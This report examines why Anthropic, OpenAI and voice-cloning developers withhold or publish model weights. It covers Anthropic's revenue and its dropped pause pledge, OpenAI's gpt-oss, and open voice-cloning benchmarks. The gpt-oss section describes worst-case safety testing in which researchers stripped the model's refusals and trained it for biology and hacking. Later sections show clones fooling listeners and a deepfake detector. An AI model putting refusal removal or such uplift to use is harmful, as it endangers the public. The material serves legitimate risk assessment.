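Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.59 billion in 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The company told investors that "substantially all" of its revenue came from its AI tools. Meta can publish a model and still earn money from advertising, and Microsoft has a cloud business, but Anthropic has no comparable source of income.

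Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47 per cent from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, when revenue had risen about 145 per cent. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but it could not meet these commitments without continuing to sell Claude on a huge scale.

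In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". TechCentral.ie reported this warning alongside the rise of cheap open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026.

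On Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to many models, open models processed 13 per cent of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent. Customers evidently sent much of their routine work to cheaper models and kept paying Anthropic for work they thought justified its price. Vercel may not be typical, but its figures are consistent with a market in which open models gain volume faster than revenue.

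Anthropic also said that models less than six months old had brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter. Older models therefore earned less than a fifth, or under $3.4 billion at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic would have lost at most that much in direct sales by publishing them. The total loss could be larger, because some customers who pay for a new Claude might settle for a free old one. Even so, the revenue argument, like the safety argument, is strong for the newest models and weaker for old ones.

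According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could cite that purpose for withholding a dangerous model or for publishing a harmless one, so the company's legal form does not determine whether it releases model weights. After the listing, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, leaving outside investors little power to force a decision on release.

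### The charge of self-interest

Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Masnick made a similar charge about Amodei's July statement, arguing that Anthropic would leave open-weight models legal but ban everything that makes them good.

Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, had set out the commercial logic in June, before the letter. AI laboratories lose money developing frontier models, and open copies then drive down the price. A laboratory can avoid this by dealing directly with users and collecting data on how they work. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's safety policies keep helping it do this. When it launched Fable, for example, the company began retaining all customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses it had promised not to retain data from. Anthropic said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it, but Stratechery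 suspects it eventually will.

Stratechery argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that they alone take the dangers of AI seriously, and that this belief lets them regard decisions that are good for business as decisions about safety. This argument is harder to answer than Masnick's charge because it does not accuse Anthropic of lying, so evidence of sincerity does not refute it.

Amodei answered that a ban on Chinese models would have protected American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". His opposition to the ban counts in his favour, since Anthropic would probably have gained from one. But the measures he supports, chip controls and action against distillation, would also help Anthropic, because they would hold back the Chinese developers who make most of the strongest open models.

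Anthropic has sometimes supported rules that would burden it. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Critics can reply that such rules burden a small competitor more than they burden Anthropic. Limiting Mythos Preview to selected customers also presumably reduced the company's sales in the spring of 2026, although cynics saw the announcement as marketing.

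Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to keep the weights of its newest models closed, so that decision doesn't show which matters more. Its old models are a better test because the danger has mostly gone and some of the commercial value remains. Anthropic keeps those weights closed too, which caution alone does not explain very well, although a company might also do this simply because publishing old weights takes work and earns nothing.

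### The pledge to pause

Anthropic gave up another form of restraint in the same year. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company was supposed to stop developing more dangerous models if stronger safeguards were not ready. Employees told one longtime critic that the policy "binds them to a mast", according to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

The policy was looser than that. The newsletter notes that the duty to pause was implicit in the original text and that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024 the company replaced some of the policy's numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, then lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

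In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivals' conduct had become an explicit reason for ending restraint, as the theory of release cascades predicts for weights, but Anthropic kept its weights private.

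The two kinds of restraint affect profit in opposite ways, and Commey's formula for a laboratory's objective helps to show why that matters. Let h be the value that a developer places on the harm its restraint prevents. A pause costs it profit c, so it will pause only while

h > c

Keeping weights closed brings in profit r. Publishing them would bring other benefits b, such as goodwill and free research by outsiders. The developer will therefore keep them closed while

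h + r > b

When rivals offer the same capability, h falls towards zero. The developer then has no reason to pause, but it will still keep its weights closed as long as r is greater than b. Competition also tends to raise c, since a company that stops while others continue loses customers and staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. On that view, even a short pause could be very expensive.

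This comparison makes it hard to attribute Anthropic's closed weights to caution alone, because caution was not enough to preserve the pledge once competitors made keeping it a disadvantage. The caution may still be sincere. A pause would stop much of a company's work, whereas a company that withholds weights can still develop and sell its models, so a developer could care a good deal about safety and still accept only the second. A decision not to pause is also easier to reverse than a decision to publish weights, because Anthropic can pause next month if it regrets continuing today, but it can never recover weights that it has published.

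In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus commits it to accepting outside evaluators within the company but makes the rest of this plan depend on the whole industry. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November, it said it had tested the model for longer than usual. Dianne Penn, who leads its research product management, said, "Pacing is not like pausing."

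## OpenAI's language models: a closed frontier and smaller open releases

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has released the weights of language models that could compete with some of its own products. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It has kept its frontier models closed, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

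Between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, OpenAI published some models for other purposes, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. But customers could use its strongest language models only through "tightly controlled interfaces", as Ruiz and Patel put it in *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*.

### From Altman's remark to the release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions from the public on Reddit on 31 January 2025, the same month DeepSeek published R1. One user asked whether he would consider releasing some model weights. eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* quotes his reply: "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He added that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and this was not its highest priority.

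Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model within months. According to TMTPost (2025), he wrote that the company had long been thinking about this but "other priorities took precedence". "Now it feels important to do," he wrote.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) reports that while OpenAI was still developing its open-weights model, it put a form on its website asking developers which open models they had used and what they wanted from a new one. Altman also promised extra safety work, because people would modify the model after its release.

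OpenAI had planned to publish the model by the end of June. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that Altman postponed it until later in the summer, saying his researchers had made unexpected progress and needed more time. When the two models came out on 5 August, he said he was excited for the world to build on AI "created in the United States, based on democratic values".

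### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion of them for each token. Each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through four of them. This design, known as a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model.

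OpenAI also compressed the weights, so the larger model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one, with 20.9 billion parameters, needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

Both models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. OpenAI added a usage policy and kept the training data private. The models handle only text. Users can set them to reason briefly or at length, and can read all of the reasoning.

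Long reasoning helped the small model a great deal in mathematics. The model generated more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition test, and with tools it scored 98.7 per cent on the 2025 problems, slightly above the larger model's 97.9. Reasoning could not make up for missing knowledge in the same way. Without web search, the small model correctly answered 6.7 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and got 91 per cent wrong.

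### What it was selling at the same time

In August 2025 OpenAI was selling two stronger reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. It had launched ChatGPT agent in July, and it released GPT-5 later in August. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b was better than the older o3-mini and came close to o4-mini. The scores below are percentages of correct answers; OpenAI did not give o3's results for the last two tests.

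| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, average of 14 languages | 75.7 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| The same questions in Yoruba | 50.1 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 6.7 | 16.8 | 23.4 | – |
| PersonQA, facts about people | 15.5 | 29.8 | 35.6 | – |

The larger open model was therefore somewhat weaker than the cheaper of OpenAI's two main reasoning models, and a new generation arrived within weeks. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it.

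The gap looks smaller when gpt-oss-120b is compared with OpenAI's older flagships. On HealthBench, which uses realistic conversations about health, it nearly matched o3 and clearly beat GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI had kept the latter two closed when they were among the best models in the world, GPT-4o in mid-2024 and o1 at the end of that year. One test can't establish that gpt-oss was better overall, but OpenAI was openly releasing abilities that it had offered only through its own service less than a year before.

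### Building the most dangerous version

Testing an open-weight model as released reveals little about what an attacker could do with it, because the attacker can fine-tune it first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) criticises earlier developers for mainly reporting how often their released models refused unsafe requests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and his colleagues at the company tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

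They first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired behaviour, in this case complying with unsafe requests. The model kept its general abilities, but its refusal rate fell to nearly zero.

They then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they taught it to search the web more effectively and trained it on material from experts and on exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they gave it 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They were imitating an attacker with technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

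OpenAI judges such results under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for models that could cause severe harm. It rates a capability "High", one level below "Critical", if it would significantly increase the risk of such harm through existing routes. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered model did best on questions it could answer from written knowledge. It did worse at working out why an experiment had failed, a skill that matters a great deal for turning instructions into a working product. The researchers also ran the same tests on three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

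| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Above the experts' score of about 20% | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above most individual experts, below their consensus answer of 80% | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the expert score of 54% | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
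| Errors in unpublished procedures | Below the strong-expert score of 36.4% | Clearly ahead of all three |

The altered model also scored below o3 on all but one of these tests, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the High level.

Malicious fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals gained nothing, and web searches helped in only 4 per cent of cases. On professional-level challenges the altered model scored three percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network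 attacks without hints. They failed mostly because they managed their time badly, misused their tools or gave up too early.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either area, even after malicious fine-tuning. The company had set the threshold, run most of the tests and interpreted the results, so it also asked outsiders to check the method: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read a draft, saw some unpublished details and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, it added the test on unpublished laboratory procedures, whose answers a model could not have seen in training.

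These results may still understate what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly little specialist training data, which included no real, previously unknown software flaws. An attacker also has more time. People will keep finding better ways to get results from models, and anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can use them on it years later.

### The comparison with models already available

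OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the biological knowledge that people could already get from open models. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss-120b generally did better than R1. But after Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them too and concluded that it would not significantly advance what open models could do in this area.

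Two Chinese companies published their model weights, and within weeks the estimated harm from publishing OpenAI's model fell. This is very close to how a release cascade works. But OpenAI had announced its plan in March, before either release, so the new models cannot have prompted its decision, though they made it easier to defend.

The biology comparison is convincing because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss and gave it tools that the Chinese models lacked. If Kimi K2 can match gpt-oss without that help, an attacker who puts the same effort into Kimi K2 will probably do at least as well. The argument is weaker for finding errors in unpublished procedures, where gpt-oss had a clear lead. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

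On hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model that it could monitor and withdraw. That comparison cannot show how much gpt-oss added to the open models hackers already had. OpenAI's argument about hacking therefore depends on gpt-oss being too weak to cause severe harm. That was reasonable in August 2025, when even o3 failed every simulated attack.

Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run or fine-tune a model, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. A capable model that fits on one chip will reach more people than one that needs many, and OpenAI had designed gpt-oss to be cheap to run.

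More generally, judging each release against earlier ones can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If every new open model scored two points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge, the score would rise by 20 points after ten releases, even though no single developer had added much. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold addresses absolute danger, since a model that crosses it is dangerous whatever other companies have published.

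The same threshold separates gpt-oss from OpenAI's current products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The company believed the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Riley reports that both GPT-6.2 models launched in November also meet the Critical threshold, including Sol, which OpenAI sells for everyday work. The tests that supported the release of gpt-oss therefore don't support publishing either model's weights, even if a rival publishes a similar model.

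### The record since gpt-oss

OpenAI has published more weights since August 2025, but for models with narrower purposes. On 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to check text against a written policy, such as a website's rules for posts. In 2026 it published Privacy Filter, which LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* describes as a model for finding and removing personal data. Both releases carry the Apache 2.0 licence.

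Neither replaced gpt-oss as a general model. In July 2026, OpenAI still described gpt-oss-120b on its Hugging Face page as its most advanced open model, almost a year after releasing it. The launches OpenAI listed from July to early November 2026 included GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, but no open-weight model. GPT-6.2, which followed on 17 November, was also closed. By then Moonshot had published Kimi K3, and Z.ai had published GLM-5.3.

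OpenAI continued to support open weights in principle. It signed the July 2026 letter supporting them, and a spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", though within a national framework. OpenAI did not explain how that framework would work. The spokesperson also said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness", but showed that the United States needed a way to test new models quickly and get the strongest ones to people who defend computer systems.

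### A small cascade or a product for developers

OpenAI's restraint held for its frontier models, since gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and much further behind GPT-5. Whether it held for the tier below is less clear, because OpenAI released the weights of a model close to o4-mini while it was still selling o4-mini.

One explanation is that a release cascade reached OpenAI but affected only its second-tier models. The timing fits, since Altman made his remark only days after R1 had shaken the industry. According to Fortune (2025), he also admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. OpenAI also took existing open models into account, since Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish.

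But OpenAI had never considered models of this class very dangerous. It had placed o3, which is stronger than gpt-oss, below the High level. If OpenAI had little fear of severe harm from such models, DeepSeek's release could not have removed much of it. OpenAI seems to have kept the models closed mostly because it could sell access to them.

The other explanation is that OpenAI wanted to win over developers who were choosing open models, many of which were Chinese. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, as saying that start-ups and developers had asked for models they could fine-tune, run on their own premises and use with full control of their data. OpenAI's help page gives similar reasons.

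OpenAI also made gpt-oss compatible with the Responses API, the company's standard interface for connecting software to its paid models. A developer who starts with the free model can therefore move to a paid one with less work. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the open models "complementary" to its other products.

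On launch day, OpenAI declined to compare the general abilities of gpt-oss with those of Chinese open models and left that to others. It did compare them in its biology tests, where doing no better than Kimi K2 helped the case for releasing the weights. The same result in a comparison of usefulness would have been bad publicity.

Goldman's reporting also suggests why OpenAI built a new model when it could have published an old one. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in the design of gpt-oss. It could therefore give developers something useful without exposing the designs behind its paid models. Patel's account may exaggerate how different gpt-oss was from those models, because OpenAI trained it to reason with techniques similar to those it had used for o3. Still, publishing the weights of GPT-4o or o1 would reveal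 how OpenAI had built them. Concern about revealing its designs could also be one reason why Anthropic has not published old versions of Claude.

The second explanation fits better. DeepSeek probably helped bring about the release of gpt-oss, mainly by showing OpenAI that developers wanted open models and would get them elsewhere. The biology comparison then removed a possible objection to releasing it. The two explanations overlap, since a rival's release can make publishing both more profitable and less harmful. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much weight Altman gave to each.

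Neither competition for developers nor rivals' open releases explains very well why OpenAI didn't release the weights of a stronger model. If it was competing for developers, it had good reason to release one in 2026, when most of the popular open-weight models on OpenRouter were Chinese. If rivals' releases were making it pointless to withhold weights, it could have released o3, which open models had also overtaken.

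OpenAI may have had other priorities, as it did before 2025. Its safety rules may also have become an obstacle. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace. They expected that safe releases would then require new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for harmful tasks. A successor good enough to compete with Kimi K3 might well cross that threshold, and OpenAI would have to justify publishing a model it considered capable of severe harm.

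## Open voice-cloning models and how well they copy a speaker

When Microsoft announced VALL-E in January 2023, people could already download models that cloned voices, but listeners in Microsoft's tests found the best-known rival clearly worse than VALL-E. By 2026, an open model could sometimes fool listeners who could compare its output with the real recording. Nobody can say exactly when open models caught up with VALL-E or OpenAI's Voice Engine, because outside researchers could not run either model on a shared test.

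### How a system copies a voice

Older methods often needed extra training for each new speaker. Current systems are "zero-shot", meaning that they can imitate a speaker who was not in their training data without any retraining. The user supplies some text and a short recording of the speaker, called a reference clip. The system then works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the reference clip into numbers.
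2. A larger model uses those numbers and the text to predict a compact description of the new speech.
3. A decoder turns the description into sound.

The description often consists of audio codes, each the number of an entry in a learned table of sound patterns. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, published in January 2026, uses such codes. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2026), one version divides speech into 12.5 slices per second and describes each slice with 16 codes. The first code mainly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other 15 add acoustic detail. A three-second clip therefore becomes about 600 codes. The model predicts the codes for new speech in order, much as a language model predicts text. VALL-E introduced this approach to speech synthesis.

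Qwen3-TTS can copy a voice from a clip in two ways. If the user provides a transcript of the clip, the model continues speaking in the same voice. Without a transcript, the model reduces the clip to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) found that clean clips with correct transcripts gave a closer copy of the voice's tone, while embeddings gave a closer copy of its timing. When the researchers replaced one word of the transcript with a wrong one, the share of outputs they flagged for repeated, skipped or invented words rose from 1.1 to 14.4 per cent. With transcripts of only three words, it reached 65 per cent.

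Other models predict a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency in a sound is from moment to moment. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *F5-TTS*, trained their model by hiding at least 70 per cent of a recording's spectrogram and having the model fill the gap, using the full transcript and whatever remained visible. To clone a voice, the model treats the reference clip as the visible part and the new sentence as the gap. It starts from random noise and refines it in 16 or 32 steps. The system first has to decide how long the new speech should last:

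new duration = clip duration × (characters in the new text ÷ characters in the clip's transcript)

If a speaker takes four seconds to say 60 characters, the model allows eight seconds for a sentence of 120 characters. It learns during training how to divide that time among the words.

### Measuring a copy

Developers usually report speaker similarity, word error rate and listener ratings.

To measure speaker similarity, a speaker-recognition model turns the reference clip and the generated speech into two lists of numbers, a and b. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

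similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The maximum similarity score is 1, which many developers write as 100, but real speech scores well below that. Chen and colleagues found that pairs of real recordings of the same speaker averaged 73 in English on a widely used test set, and 76 in Chinese. A clone can score higher than another real recording of the speaker, perhaps because it also copies the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood in the original clip. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that two common recognition models often ranked the same systems differently.

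Word error rate measures whether the system spoke the right words. A speech recogniser, usually OpenAI's Whisper for English, transcribes the output, and the tester compares the transcript with the original text:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the text

For Chinese, testers calculate the error rate by character. The error rate does not reflect whose voice it is, so a system could get a perfect score while sounding nothing like the target speaker. Genuine English recordings had an error rate of 2.06 per cent in tests by Chen and colleagues, and several recent models score lower. The developers of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS found that reducing the error rate further made speech less natural and expressive.

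Listeners can notice things that both automatic measures miss, but developers tend to use few listeners. In *SemaVoice* (2026), for example, 12 people rated 20 utterances on a five-point scale for naturalness and similarity. Scores from different panels are hard to compare. Raters also usually don't know the speaker, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a relative or colleague would believe the voice.

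### What was available when the closed models appeared

James Betker, an independent developer, released the open model Tortoise in 2022 and advised users to supply at least three voice clips of about ten seconds each. Microsoft compared VALL-E with YourTTS, another open model of the time. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that listeners rated VALL-E's similarity to the speaker 0.93 points higher than YourTTS's on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, but only 0.11 points higher on VCTK, a collection of sentences read in various accents. Microsoft ran these tests itself and did not include Tortoise. The results suggest that VALL-E had no open equivalent when Microsoft decided to withhold it, at least for cloning a voice from three seconds of speech.

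Two more open voice-cloning models were available by the time OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024. The start-up Coqui had released XTTS-v2 in November 2023, and MyShell, another start-up, had released OpenVoice around the end of that year. XTTS-v2 needed a six-second clip of the speaker, and OpenVoice also worked from a short clip. Voice Engine used 15 seconds. OpenAI presented its model with audio samples and accounts from early customers but did not publish scores on a shared test, so there is no like-for-like comparison between Voice Engine and either open model. The open models could also clone a voice from a short clip, but nobody has shown that they did it as well as Voice Engine.

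Microsoft announced VALL-E 2 in June 2024 and claimed "human parity" in the title of its paper (*VALL-E 2*, 2024). Four months later, Chen and colleagues released F5-TTS and compared its scores with those Microsoft had reported for VALL-E 2, both on audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech.

| Measure | VALL-E 2 | F5-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the clones | 64.3 | 66 |
| Similarity of real recordings in the same test | 75.4 | 69 |
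| Word error rate of the clones | 2.44% | 2.42% |
| Word error rate of real recordings in the same test | 2.2% | 2.23% |

The developers of VALL-E 2 and F5-TTS tested them on different parts of LibriSpeech, and the real recordings' similarity scores differ by more than six points, so the tests were not equally hard. The two models look about equal, and F5-TTS comes closer to the real recordings in its own test than VALL-E 2 does in its test. Chen and colleagues complain that a fair comparison is difficult because most developers of earlier English models had not published their lists of reference clips. They published their own list of 1,127 samples, but only Microsoft can run VALL-E 2 on it.

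F5-TTS is a reasonable candidate for an open equivalent of VALL-E 2, and it took little computing power to train. A team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained it on a public collection of about 100,000 hours of speech, using eight data-centre chips for a little over a week. The model has 336 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

The method Microsoft published for VALL-E probably helped other developers catch up. Baroudi and colleagues say that models like VALL-E made this kind of cloning practical, and that many open systems followed.

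### Scores on a shared test

Most developers now use a test set from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance published it in June 2024 when it announced its Seed-TTS model, but withheld the model. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes the test set as 1,088 English samples from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and 2,020 Chinese samples from another collection. Each model tested receives a clip of about three seconds and has to speak a new sentence in that voice.

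The widest comparison on this test is in *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com. It includes the following systems, some of which have closed weights:

| System | Date | English similarity | Chinese similarity | English word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS | June 2024 | 76.2 | 79.6 | 2.25% |
| F5-TTS | October 2024 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 2.00% |
| MegaTTS 3 | March 2025 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 2.79% |
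| VibeVoice | August 2025 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 3.04% |
| Qwen3-TTS | January 2026 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 1.23% |
| VoxCPM2 | June 2026 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 1.84% |
| dots.tts | June 2026 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 1.30% |
| FireRedTTS3 | August 2026 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 1.64% |

JD.com was promoting its own model, and small differences between these scores mean little because developers report different results for the same model. SemaVoice's developers give F5-TTS 64.7 for English similarity, more than two points below JD.com's figure. JD.com gives Qwen3-TTS a Chinese error rate of 1.22 per cent, whereas Alibaba reports 0.77.

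F5-TTS scored nine points below Seed-TTS on speaker similarity in English, and Qwen3-TTS was still more than four points behind 19 months after ByteDance announced Seed-TTS. On this measure, open voice models lagged much further behind closed ones than open language models did. Both open models were already more intelligible than Seed-TTS, though, making fewer word errors.

Dots.tts and FireRedTTS3 scored higher on speaker similarity than Seed-TTS in both languages, and higher than pairs of real recordings of the same person. These scores show what developers could build by mid-2026. Qwen3-TTS is a safer example of what anyone could use, because Alibaba published its weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

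Alibaba compared four versions of its open Qwen3-TTS model with the paid services of MiniMax and ElevenLabs, on a different test set covering ten languages. In English, the Qwen versions scored between 77.5 and 82.9 for similarity, compared with 75.6 for MiniMax and 61.3 for ElevenLabs. In each language, at least one Qwen version scored highest. Alibaba ran the test itself, but others can repeat it because both paid services are on general sale, unlike VALL-E and Voice Engine, which never were.

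### What listeners notice

Baroudi and colleagues played listeners two versions of the same words, a real recording and a clone, and asked which was real, a harder task than rating clips. Listeners who could not tell the difference would choose the clone about half the time. The researchers tested XTTS-v2, F5-TTS, Qwen3-TTS and Chatterbox, a model Resemble AI released in 2025. All four models received the same reference clips, taken from meetings recorded with distant microphones.

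They also ran the recordings through AASIST, a program designed to detect synthetic speech. AASIST is useful only if it flags clones more often than real recordings.

| System | Clone chosen as real by listeners | Clones flagged by AASIST | Real recordings flagged by AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS with speaker embedding | 35.6% | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3-TTS with transcript | 27.0% | 13% | 17% |
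| Chatterbox | 9.0% | 24% | 19% |
| XTTS-v2 | 6.0% | 89% | 17% |
| F5-TTS | 1.0% | 36% | 14% |

If these results are typical, open models improved greatly between the end of 2023 and early 2026. XTTS-v2, one of the models available when OpenAI announced Voice Engine, rarely fooled listeners, and AASIST detected most of its clones. Qwen3-TTS fooled listeners about a third of the time, and AASIST was useless against it. However, the panel had only three listeners, too few to show whether the small difference between the two ways of using Qwen3-TTS is real.

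F5-TTS produced the least convincing clones in the test, even though it scored highest on the researchers' combined measure of how well each model copied the speaker. Across the five set-ups, those with higher speaker scores tended to fool fewer listeners. This is a good reason not to treat a higher speaker-similarity score as proof of a better clone, though five set-ups are too few to establish a general rule.

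The listeners explained afterwards how they had decided. All three noticed missing background sounds, such as other people talking, and two noticed missing breaths and microphone noise. All three heard differences in pace, because real speakers vary their speed within a sentence while clones tend to keep a steady rate. Clones also sounded emotionally flatter when the original was an acted scene.

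Some of these clues would be less useful outside the laboratory. The listeners could compare each clone with a genuine recording of the same sentence, which a person answering a telephone call cannot do. Clean, calm speech is also easier to copy. Across 13 automatic measures comparing clones with real recordings, the type of recording explained 63 per cent of the variation in the results, while the choice of system explained 15 per cent. Chatterbox did slightly better than Qwen3-TTS on audiobook readings, with XTTS-v2 not far behind, but every system did badly on air-traffic-control radio.

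### Publishing a model without its speaker encoder

A developer can publish most of a voice-cloning system and still control which voices people clone by withholding the encoder that processes the reference clip. Without the encoder, users can't add new voices, but they can run the rest of the system with voices the developer has already encoded.

In March 2025, ByteDance published MegaTTS 3's speech-generating model under the Apache 2.0 licence. It withheld the encoder's parameters "for security issues", according to the model's Hugging Face page, but supplied encoded versions of some voices. Researchers who wanted another voice could submit a clip of up to 24 seconds, and ByteDance promised to publish the encoded version after checking the clip for safety problems.

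Under this arrangement, a researcher can study the published weights and generate speech from any text in an available voice without ByteDance knowing. ByteDance still decides whether to allow each new voice, as it would if it ran a service, but it does not check what people later make that voice say.

Mistral AI published Voxtral TTS in March 2026 with a similar restriction. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a model that can imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio. According to the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models, the public weights leave out the encoder that processes reference audio, so users cannot clone a voice with them. Users get 20 preset voices, and Mistral AI directs anyone who wants another to its online studio.

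In Mistral's headline result, from a voice-cloning test, listeners preferred Voxtral to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial model, in 68.4 per cent of comparisons. The test used reference clips, which the public version can't process, so the result applies to a version people can't download.

ByteDance gave security as its reason for withholding the encoder. Mistral gives no reason on its page for the model, but it had an obvious commercial motive. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that the open version's licence rules out commercial use and that Mistral charges $0.016 per 1,000 characters for speech generated through its API. A business that wants its own voice therefore has to become a Mistral customer. Mistral may also have wanted to prevent misuse, since running a service lets it refuse requests to copy someone's voice.

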